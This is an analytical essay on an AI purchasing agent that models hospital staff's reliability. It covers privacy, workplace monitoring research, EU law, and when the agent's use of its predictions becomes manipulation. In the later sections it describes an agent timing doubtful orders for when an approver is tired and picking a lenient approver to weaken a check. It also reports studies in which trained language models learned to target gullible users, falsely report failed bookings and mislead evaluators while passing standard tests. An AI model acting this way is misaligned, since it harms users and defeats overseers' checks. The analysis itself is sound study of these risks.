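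These limits can miss distracted drivers, because drivers often glance back and forth. A technical study for the European Commission cites research that set the threshold at more than two seconds of looking away within any six. If a driver repeatedly looks at a phone for three seconds and then at the road for one second, they look away for at least four seconds in every six but may never trigger the warning. The Commission plans to adopt rules on intermittent distraction, and on drivers whose minds are elsewhere, by July 2027.

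Two crashes in the United States show what can happen when driver monitoring fails. In 2024, Ford cars using the BlueCruise hands-free system hit stationary vehicles in Texas and Pennsylvania, killing three people. Fortune (2026) reports that the system failed to recognise that both drivers were distracted, one by looking for a charging station on the navigation screen and the other apparently by looking at a phone. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026), from the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, lists the limits of driver monitoring among the safety issues, along with drink-driving. Detecting distraction may not have been enough to prevent the Texas crash, since the driver received two alerts 30 seconds beforehand, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

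The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that none of the 14 partial automation systems it rated met all its requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's came very close, so they were not unusually poor. Drivers also learn what a monitor measures. The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study of 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. The car judged their attention only by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, which a driver can supply without looking at the road. If an agent measured Ana's responsiveness, she could satisfy the measure in the same way, by replying "looking into it" to every message.

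Drivers still seem willing to accept monitoring. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners of cars with a camera that watches the driver, and 87% said they had it on for most or all of their drives. But these people had bought a car with the camera, and The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the European rules.

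A car that hands control to a sleeping driver may kill them, so checking the driver is worth a brief loss of privacy even if the monitor catches only some of these cases. The driver is also among the first to benefit, and there is rarely anyone else in the car who could take over.

### From the car to the office

An office agent seldom works with such high stakes. Most late answers about gloves cost the hospital money or cause inconvenience, and Ben is available as a backup. The comparison is closer when a delay could harm a patient within the hour, as with a request for blood or a missing drug.

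The short horizon is easier to copy. A car has to detect whether the driver can respond in the next few seconds, and last month's drives matter little for that. The purchasing agent could check whether Ana is on duty before sending her an urgent question, then discard the answer after using it. It could also copy the presumption that a person is unavailable until there is evidence otherwise, and have a safe fallback ready, just as the car can stop.

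Purpose is the hardest feature to carry over to an office agent. Both European regulations require the warning systems to keep only the data they need and to work as a closed loop, and the distraction rules also forbid the system from identifying the driver. An office agent has to identify Ana, and her manager may find its records useful for other purposes. A carmaker has to design its system within such limits to get it approved, but the hospital would have to forbid those other uses itself.

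A closed loop of this kind could hold Ana's reply times for a week and then delete them. It could not help much in estimating Ben's competence, which requires months of answers recorded under his name. The car offers no precedent for keeping such a record, so the hospital would have to justify it by the harm Ben's wrong answers could do. A ward short of gloves can usually borrow a box from next door, so for questions about gloves, asking Ana to check the expensive orders would probably be enough.

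## What the agent records about people and who sees it

Electric Elves, an office system whose agents moved meetings for their users, embarrassed some of those users. Tambe and colleagues count privacy among the project's main lessons. One user blamed traffic for being late, but the system showed him at a café. It revealed that another was in his office when he was pretending to be away. Attendance records showed that a senior researcher came late to meetings with students and on time to meetings with senior colleagues. Ratings of colleagues' importance also leaked.

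The problem for the man in his office was that the system collected his location at all. He could once have had a quiet afternoon by closing his door and staying silent, but a system that tracks everyone's location prevents that even if it never makes a mistake.

The attendance records did harm because of what people could infer from them. Each entry showed only that someone had arrived late for one meeting, which everyone in the room already knew. But anyone who sorted the entries by the rank of the other people present could conclude that the researcher cared less about students' time. Ana's reply times could reveal private information in the same way, for example if she stops replying every other Thursday afternoon because she has a medical appointment.

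The leaked ratings are a case of disclosure. An agent that reschedules meetings has a legitimate use for such ratings, since keeping some people waiting causes more problems than keeping others waiting. A rating can be sensible for that purpose and still hurt the colleague who finds out about it.

The problem in the café case was that location data was reused for another purpose. An agent needs this data to forecast whether its user will make a meeting, but here it also exposed the user's false excuse. Even if he shouldn't have lied, the same data would have exposed someone who blamed traffic to avoid mentioning a clinic visit or a job interview. Many people use small lies like that to keep such things private at work.

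A hospital that fixes one of these problems can easily leave the others unsolved. Passwords limit disclosure, for instance, but a manager with authorised access can still draw conclusions about Ana's Thursdays.

### Norms that come with the information

Very little of this information was secret, so a theory that equates privacy with secrecy can't explain what went wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed an alternative, contextual integrity, which holds that information should be shared according to the norms of the setting it came from. A family doctor can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Whether sharing is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

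Suppose the purchasing agent logs how long Ana takes to reply, and her manager asks for the log before her annual review.

| | The agent times its next question | The manager prepares a review |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana, by replying | The agent |
| Recipient | The agent | Her manager |
| Kind of information | When she answered a message | Evidence of how hard she works |
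| Terms | A by-product of answering, used to ask at a better time | Passed on without her knowledge, used to decide her pay |

Every row except the first changes. The log is also worse evidence for the manager than it was for the agent. Ana may be slow because five other agents write to her, or because she checks with the ward before she answers, which would help explain why she is right 95% of the time. The agent didn't need to record these reasons to decide when to ask her, so the manager won't find them in the log.

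Contextual integrity works best where norms are settled, and there are few settled norms about what an AI agent may pass on. Ben may assume that management can read anything he types into a work system, while Ana assumes it can't. Nissenbaum would ask whether a new flow of information serves the setting's purposes and values better than the existing arrangement does.

That test sometimes supports disclosure. If Ben's wrong answers leave a ward without a drug, his manager should hear about it. But hospitals already have incident reports for this, which describe what happened and let the person explain. And if the manager wants to know why orders go out late, the median reply time for the whole office will usually be enough.

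### What monitoring does to workers

*How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes a study in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. When managers had access to the monitoring data, participants saw more invasion of privacy, felt more anxious about evaluation and accepted the monitoring less. People may react differently in a real workplace, but the situation studied is almost the same as the agent's log being used in Ana's review.

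Far more research compares monitored workers with unmonitored ones. Two meta-analyses pool the results of many earlier studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covers 73 samples with 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covers 70 samples. Both report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

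| Correlation of monitoring with | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Feeling that privacy is invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | Not studied |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing | Not studied | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

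These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of its staff and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored staff had above-median stress, compared with 46% of the others. With a correlation of 0.19, the figures would be 58% and 42%. The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* cites a wider gap, with 56% of monitored workers reporting stress at work compared with 40% of the rest. That gap is weak evidence that monitoring causes stress, because closely monitored jobs may be more stressful for other reasons.

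The evidence that monitoring improves performance is weak. Ravid and colleagues found a small positive correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance on people's main tasks. But a larger analysis that Ravid published in 2022, with more than 23,000 people, found no correlation, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, also judges the overall effect to be neutral, and suggests that the averages may be small because opposite effects cancel out.

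Individual studies do find benefits. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) linked monitoring to better performance among 223 employees in China, partly because it went with greater confidence in their own abilities. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance site Upwork, described in Scientific American, the best performers' productivity fell by nearly 20% when they were allowed to switch off monitoring software without being told why. It didn't fall when they were told that the permission was a reward for good work, so how people interpret monitoring seems to matter as much as the software.

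Most of these studies concern systems that employers use to judge workers or speed them up, and much of the field research comes from call centres. The purchasing agent only times replies to its own messages, so it may well bother people less. Ravid and colleagues' breakdown by purpose gives this some support. Monitoring used to compare, reward or punish people correlated at −0.20 with their attitudes to work, while monitoring for administration or safety correlated at 0.05, though from only three samples. The correlations with stress were nearly the same, at 0.15 and 0.16. A harmless purpose may therefore help preserve Ana's goodwill but not reduce her stress.

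If managers could see the log, people would come to associate an administrative record with reward and punishment. Setting Ana a target for reply times would be even worse. In Siegel and colleagues' analysis, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 where people had performance targets and −0.08 where they didn't. Targets can also lead people to improve what the employer measures at the expense of something else. Scientific American cites a 2020 study in which electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more.

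### European law in December 2026

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union, where workers have much more protection from monitoring than in the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, and it lists reliability as an example, along with performance at work, behaviour and location.

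A reliability model fits that definition even if no manager ever reads it. An implicit estimate probably does too. An agent that reads Ben's apologies and then checks his answers twice has used personal data to evaluate him, even if it never stored a score. The hospital is responsible because it decides why and how the agent uses the data.

The GDPR permits profiling if the hospital has a legal basis and a specific purpose, uses only the data that the purpose requires, and deletes or anonymises the data once they are no longer needed. Staff consent is a weak legal basis because employees can't easily refuse their employer. If the hospital later wants to use the log for appraisals, it must normally show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. It has to consider, among other factors, the context in which it collected the data and its relationship with the person, which makes the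 legal test fairly similar to Nissenbaum's.

People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Sending a question about gloves to Ben instead of Ana is far too minor to count, but ending Chloe's work may count if the hospital provides much of her income. Having a manager sign off on the agent's score does not always exempt the hospital from the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it when deciding about a contract.

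These rules may change. In May 2026, PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend EU laws on data use and data protection.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour in work-related relationships. An agent that sends questions to Ben because Ana is slow arguably allocates tasks based on behaviour. The hospital could object that it bought the agent to order gloves, and that choosing whom to ask is a narrow procedural task, which the Act can exempt. But that exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so the agent's reliability model would rule it out. The hospital could still argue that the agent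 was intended only to order gloves, though this is easier to argue for an agent that keeps rough reply times than for one that ranks staff by accuracy.

The hospital has time to settle the matter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the main high-risk requirements to such systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review confirms that this covers AI used in employment, which would otherwise have come under the rules in August 2026. Systems already in use by the new date must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore install the agent in 2026 and stay outside the requirements until someone significantly changed its design, though that may happen soon because agents are developing quickly.

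Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way someone types. The agent therefore may not conclude from Ana's voice that she is annoyed. But this ban doesn't stop it from drawing that conclusion from the wording of her emails, which is the more likely source for an agent built on a language model.

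### When agents hire people

If Chloe finds her work through an online platform, the Platform Work Directive may protect her. *A window of opportunity at risk*, published in Internet Policy Review, explains that the Directive requires platforms to be open about the algorithms they use to manage work, and requires people to make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Its limits on automated monitoring also cover the self-employed. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, whatever the source, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. Chloe would have more protection than Ana for emotional data, because the platform could not use even the wording of her messages to judge her mood.

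EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress in August as slow and expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it becomes national law.

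Services where agents hire people fit these rules awkwardly. Pereira (2026), in *RentAHuman.ai*, describes how people on that site list where they are, what they can do and what they charge. An agent can then post a job, choose someone and pay them through a technical connection, with no human manager involved. (The count of listings that Pérez Colomé reported suggests that people still post most of the jobs.)

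Suppose Chloe gets her night deliveries through a site like this. The site may keep a rating of her, and the hospital's agent may keep its own note that she usually declines at €50. The Directive applies to platforms that organise the work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The site probably counts if it ranks Chloe by how often she accepts jobs, or suspends her account when she refuses too many, but probably not if it only displays her advertisement. The hospital is the customer in either case, so the Directive doesn't cover its agent's note, even if the note loses her more work than the site's rating does.

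The GDPR covers the hospital's note, but it exempts what private individuals do for purely personal or household reasons. It may therefore not cover a note that somebody's personal assistant keeps after Chloe declines to pick up a parcel. One such note hardly matters, but it would matter much more if the company that supplies these assistants pooled the notes from all its customers. People Chloe has never dealt with could then learn that she once refused a night drive. The household exemption would not protect the company, so it would have to justify the pooling.

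### What it costs to keep less

The hospital can reduce most of these risks by limiting what the agent stores, though this usually makes the agent's estimates less accurate. Deleting old data reduces accuracy least for estimates of responsiveness. Suppose Ana used to answer 90% of messages the same day, but changed shifts four weeks ago and now answers 30%. A record of the whole year puts her at 85%, while a record of the last four weeks gives her current rate, so deleting the older data improves the estimate. The agent can also gradually give each answer less weight as it ages, which avoids a sudden loss of evidence on the day of deletion.

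Competence usually changes more slowly, and the agent needs more answers to measure it. If Ben answers ten questions a week and the agent eventually learns whether each answer was right, it can estimate his 80% accuracy to within about 25 percentage points from a week's record, 7 points from three months' and 3 points from a year's. Keeping three months of records instead of a week's helps the agent much more in deciding whom to ask, but extending them to a year adds little.

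Ben's messages can be deleted much sooner. To estimate his accuracy on a given subject, the agent needs only the number of answers he got right and the number he got wrong, so deleting the text afterwards doesn't make the estimate less accurate. It does make the score harder to contest, because nobody can check whether a hurried or badly worded question caused a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of disputed answers until the dispute is settled. If the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the hospital will also have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. In that case, the logs should contain as little about Ben as possible.

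Coarse categories lose little useful information when their boundaries fall where the agent's decision changes. In the earlier example of the substitute gloves, the agent should wait for Ana if she takes less than 12 minutes on average and act alone if she takes longer. Two categories, above and below 12 minutes, would serve that decision as well as an exact figure. But with a single category for "under an hour", an agent that always waited would get 2.5 instead of 4 when Ana's average was 15 minutes, and one that never waited would get 4 instead of 5 when her average was 10.

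But the right boundary depends on the task. If delay did half as much harm, the boundary would be 24 minutes. So an agent with many kinds of questions needs several categories, but probably not very many. If it sorts people's availability into three equal bands and assumes the middle of each, its estimate is off by at most 17 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' simulations suggest that an error of about that size usually does little harm.

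The agent could go further and store figures only for the purchasing office as a whole. Staff might prefer this, since *Monitoring what and how* (2015) found worse attitudes to work where monitoring focused on individuals. But the agent would then have no basis for choosing between Ben and Ana. If the agent can wait an hour, picking one at random gets a correct answer 55% of the time, compared with 72% for asking Ben. If it can wait a day, a random pick gets one 85% of the time, compared with 90% for asking Ana. Asking both would do better than a random pick but would interrupt a second person.

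Another option is to keep Ana's reply record on her own computer, where a small program would send the purchasing agent only a prediction of whether she will answer by four o'clock. The agent could judge responsiveness almost as well this way. But in judging competence, it could not compare one person's answers with another's or draw on experience with other staff. That experience matters most when someone's own record is short, as Ben's was after four answers. The hospital can recover most of its benefit by sharing only the staff average. Local storage also protects Ana less if the hospital owns the computer and can read whatever is on it.

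Restricting an estimate to the task for which the agent made it doesn't reduce accuracy in that task, but it rules out other uses, some of them good. A manager who can't see that Ben struggles with questions about bed equipment can't offer him training in it unless he asks. A written rule may not be enough to enforce the restriction, because an agent built on a language model also talks to managers. If the model's input includes its notes on Ben, a manager may only have to ask, "Who keeps getting these orders wrong?" The hospital can guard against this by keeping the estimates in a separate program that returns only whom to ask and when, so that the model has no figures to repeat. Someone who deliberately tracked where the questions went could still work out a good deal about Ben.

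## When prediction becomes manipulation

Hiding the agent's estimates from managers doesn't limit what the agent itself does with them. Suppose it has learned that Ben checks large orders less carefully after five o'clock. It could send him large orders earlier, or it could hold a doubtful one until half past five, when he will probably approve it without checking closely. Most people would call holding the order back manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes it manipulative, and some of the agent's other options count as manipulation under only some of their definitions.

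### Hidden influence and faulty influence

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons, and from coercion, which leaves no reasonable alternative. Many forms of influence fall between these two, including flattery, guilt trips and nagging.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Waiting until Ben is tired is the same method, though tiredness is a much milder weakness.

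Manipulation isn't always covert. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as counterexamples to the view that manipulation is hidden influence.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. A guilt trip counts as manipulation even when its target sees what is going on, because the guilt is excessive. Nagging is harder to fit in, since a parent nagged into buying a phone may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle broadened the theory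 to cover any influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against their better judgment.

Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about which standard to use in judging what is faulty. Noggle's early version uses the manipulator's standard, while others use an objective one. The difference matters for an agent that sincerely believes something false.

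Manipulation is harder to identify in software than in people, because software may not have intentions in the ordinary sense. Michael Klenk, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, holds that manipulation requires only carelessness. On his view, someone manipulates another person by influencing them without regard to whether the method shows them any reason to do what the influencer wants. An agent would therefore be manipulative if it found that messages sent at half past five get approved and kept sending them then.

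Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes and don't commit to one definition:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as though it had reasoned or planned how the influence would serve some objective. This requires no conscious purpose.
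- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change what they do, believe or prefer.
- **Harm:** on one proposal, the person is worse off than if the system had not acted.

None of these is easy to establish. A system may not act on an incentive to influence people, and it can influence them by accident without one. Evidence of intent may lie inside a model that nobody can fully interpret. People who are asked whether a system influenced them may be mistaken, or may just agree with the suggestion. Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observed.

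### Ben after five o'clock

The table applies these accounts to five things that the agent could do with its estimate of Ben.

| What the agent does | Susser and colleagues: hidden, and exploits a weakness | Noggle: induces a fault or mistake | Carroll and colleagues: which features are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends him large orders before noon | No. He may not know the reason, but it exploits nothing | No. He judges better | Intent, and perhaps covertness |
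| Asks at half past five and warns him that the quantity is unusual | No. He can see the warning | No. It directs his attention to what matters | Intent |
| Holds a doubtful order until half past five because he will approve it | Yes | Yes | All four, if the order is wrong |
| Asks him and not Ana because he is more lenient | Doubtful | Probably not | Incentive and intent, covertness towards the hospital, and harm if the order is wrong |
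| Sends a reminder every ten minutes until he gives in | No. He can see what it is doing | Yes, on the 2025 version | Incentive and intent, and harm if the order is wrong |

Everyone agrees about the first three, but a warning can itself mislead. Telling Ben "This is twice the usual quantity" helps him judge the order. "The ward runs out tonight unless you approve this" may be just as true, but if the agent could equally well borrow stock from another ward, the message draws his attention to the wrong thing.

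Choosing Ben for his leniency is the most awkward case, because he considers the order exactly as he would have anyway. The philosopher Joel Rudinow gave a similar example, in which a man who wants a hospital bed pretends to a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist on duty doesn't believe him, but the hospital's rules require her to grant the officer's request. The man has deceived the officer, but he has only arranged the psychiatrist's situation so that she has to admit him.

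The agent does something like this to the approval process. If it manipulates anyone, it manipulates the hospital, which wanted a real check and gets the weaker of the two available. There would be nothing to object to if the agent chose Ben because Ana was away and the order couldn't wait. An auditor who saw only the message to Ben could not tell why the agent chose him. (Whether the agent may pass over an approver for being unreliable is a question about authority, discussed later.)

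### One estimate, two uses

An estimate of when Ben makes mistakes is equally informative about how to prevent them and how to cause them. Some invented figures show how the agent's objective decides which use it makes of the estimate. Say that one large order in ten is a mistake, and that Ben is stricter in the morning with sound and mistaken orders alike:

| | Before noon | After five |
|---|---|---|
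| Chance that Ben approves a sound order | 90% | 98% |
| Chance that Ben approves a mistaken order | 20% | 60% |
| Approvals per 100 orders | 83 | 94 |
| Mistaken orders placed per 100 | 2 | 6 |

An agent scored on the number of approvals does best by asking for approval after five. If it instead gains 1 point for each sound order placed and loses 10 for each mistaken one, 100 orders are worth 61 points before noon and 28 after five, so it should ask in the morning.

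A better objective helps less than this suggests, because the agent also estimates whether each order is sound. If it is 99% sure that an order is sound, it expects Ben's extra strictness in the morning to do more harm than good. Even with the heavy penalty for mistakes, a hundred such orders are worth 87 before noon and 91 after five. An agent with the right objective would still send Ben the orders it is surest about when he is least likely to look at them.

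Under the early version of Noggle's account, this agent might not be manipulating Ben, since it isn't trying to give him a belief it considers false. That seems to me the wrong result for an approval rule, and a reason to prefer an objective standard or Klenk's standard of carelessness. The hospital wants Ben's approval because the agent can be sure of something and still be wrong, as it might have been about the ward's double order of gloves.

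An agent can manipulate Ben through its choice of when to write to him, even though it has to write at some hour and he will be more or less alert whichever it picks. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, often argue that such influence is unavoidable. A doctor, for example, has to state either the survival rate or the death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

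Carroll and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by limiting what the system can affect, or by having it choose actions as if they had no effect on the person. The hospital could do the first by holding all approval requests in a queue and releasing them at ten each morning. Urgent orders would need an exception, and someone other than the agent should decide which orders are urgent.

### Models that learned whom to target

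So far the agent has known about Ben's weakness and planned around it. Training can produce similar behaviour even if no one, including the developer, planned it.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down from simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. In one setting, it acted as a therapist to users drawn to behavior such as drug use or theft. At first, all of these users rewarded the model for encouraging the behavior, and after a few rounds of training it began to do so.

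The researchers then made most of the users sensible. The rest had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else decent advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't state outright that the users were gullible.

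Such a model is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with that share of susceptible users also scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

The remedies were disappointing too. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. A second remedy used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In a setting where the model booked travel, the filter stopped it from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit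 New York in such weather.

These were small models from 2024, and every user was simulated from a description that included how gullible they were, which real users don't come with. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion needs only a small minority of real users to reward the wrong things, which is plausible. For the purchasing agent, that minority could be the same person at certain times of day. If its training rewarded approvals, it could learn to treat Ben properly in the morning and differently after five, and his monthly figures would hardly show it.

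### Models that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how people judged answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model that imitates their ratings. Thirty-five people had three minutes each to check an answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to check a computer program.

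After the training, people approved more answers, by 6 to 9 percentage points for the stories and 14 for the programs, but the answers were hardly more often correct. People also got worse at spotting errors, and in one version of the story task they accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before the training. The models had learned to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

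Later work has weakened this result considerably. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna and Lukas Fluri, advised by Micah Carroll, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to 86 to 88% of the questions. The model that supplied the reward didn't see the story at all. Under these conditions, the model being trained could only learn to sound right. When they restored the full stories, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

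Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, and the others reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with people. The newer model explains part of the difference, because the problem disappeared even when they cut the stories short again, though the model then learned very little. Still, the original study is no longer good evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. They accept that the incentive is real, and say it has already led commercial systems trained on user feedback to mislead people.

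The flaw that makes the experiment a bad test of normal training also makes it more like an office. The purchasing agent often doesn't know whether a ward has opened new beds, and at half past five Ben won't look it up. If the agent is rewarded for approvals, it can then improve only by making its message more persuasive. This doesn't follow if nothing rewards approvals, but the reward need not come from training. A hospital could tell the agent to raise its approval rate, or the agent could keep notes on which messages worked.

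*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, reports Shen and colleagues' finding that agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs in everyday advice conversations, at least in the short term. This shows that such steering can work, but not how often deployed agents attempt it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) does describe a security test in which agents took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations.

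### Could the agent explain it to Ben?

A simple rule would settle most of Ben's cases without defining manipulation: the agent may use an estimate of him only in ways it could openly explain to him. Anthropic included a version of this rule in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic calls it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable sharing, or that it expects would upset the person.

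The agent could tell Ben, "I send you large orders before noon because you catch more mistakes then." It could not tell him, "I kept this one until half past five because you would approve it without reading it," and not just because that is rude. Once Ben heard it, he would read the order, and the plan would fail. (The rule requires only that the agent could give the explanation. What happens when agents do tell people such things is a separate question.)

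The explanation also has to be acceptable to everyone whose check the agent might be avoiding. Ben may not mind hearing that the agent chose him because Ana would have said no, but Ana and the hospital would mind.

Nagging shows that openness isn't enough. "I will remind you every ten minutes until you approve this" hides nothing, and it works just as well after Ben has heard it. Anthropic's version catches some of these cases because Ben would be annoyed, but annoyance is a poor guide. He might be just as annoyed to learn that the agent double-checks his answers about bed equipment, a sensible precaution. It is better to add a second condition, that the influence must leave Ben at least as able to judge the order on its merits. This rules out wearing him down but still allows the agent to double-check his answers.

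The rule can also forbid too much. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether Ben still reads orders late in the day, so the agent sends him a fake order at 5:30 p.m. with an obviously wrong quantity. The agent can't tell him it's a test at the time without ruining the check. But the hospital can announce in advance that it sometimes sends test orders, at any hour, and the check will still work. The rule should therefore apply to the agent's general practice and not to each message. It would still forbid saving doubtful orders for when Ben is tired, because that practice would not work if the hospital announced it.

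In practice, the agent may also be a bad judge of its own explanations. When Williams and colleagues had a manipulative model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The purchasing agent might similarly explain that it writes to Ben at half past five to avoid interrupting his mornings. Ben would probably accept this explanation, but it might be false, and the hospital can check it against the log. An agent trying to protect Ben's mornings would send routine orders late in the day too, so if only the doubtful ones arrive then, the explanation is wrong, even if the agent gives it sincerely.

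## Whether it is disrespectful to predict a person's failures

Even if the agent could openly explain every use it makes of its estimates, Ana might object to being the subject of one. When she misses a deadline, a colleague would ask what happened, while the agent just lowers a number. Her objection has three premises:

1. Respecting people means treating them as agents who act for reasons and can answer for what they do.
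2. A reliability model treats people as mechanisms with failure rates.
3. Nobody can treat a person as a mechanism and as an answerable agent at the same time.

If all three are true, modelling Ana's reliability is disrespectful even if the model is accurate. The first is hard to deny, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other two.

### Involvement and detachment

In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher Strawson (1962) described two attitudes people take towards each other. The participant attitude is the one people take in ordinary dealings, and it includes gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which respond to how much goodwill others show. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you would resent the contempt far more. Taking the objective attitude means seeing a person as something to manage,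 cure, train or avoid. It can include fear or pity but not resentment, and someone whose attitude is wholly objective can only pretend to reason with the other person.

A failure rate does look like part of the objective attitude, which gives the second premise some support. The third premise is weaker, because Strawson called the two attitudes opposed but "not altogether exclusive". He allowed that people sometimes look objectively at normal adults, as a refuge from the strains of involvement, as an aid to policy, or out of curiosity. A ward manager who never schedules training after a night shift predicts that tired staff will learn badly, but she can still argue with any of them as an equal.

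However, Strawson thought that human beings can't keep this up for long, whereas an agent could view Ana objectively in every exchange for years, and so could the agents in other departments. Strawson accepted stepping back from a relationship occasionally, so his view is a poor defence of an agent that does it all the time.

Recording the reasons for a person's failures can help. Strawson separates two kinds of excuse. "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative" change our view of what happened, but we still see the person as fully responsible. "He's only a child" changes our view of the person. If the agent notes that Ana missed a deadline because a patient collapsed, it records an excuse of the first kind, which answerable people often give each other. A count of missed deadlines omits that excuse, just as a count of Chloe's refusals omits the hour and the fee.

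### Taking Ana at her word

At nine o'clock, Ana promises to answer a question about dressings by noon. She has made the same promise five times before and missed the deadline each time.

*The Promising Puzzle* explains why such promises trouble philosophers. It seems that people should promise only what they rationally believe they will do, and believe only what their evidence supports. But then people with poor records should not promise to be on time, to stay faithful or to quit smoking, even though these are some of the most important promises anyone makes.

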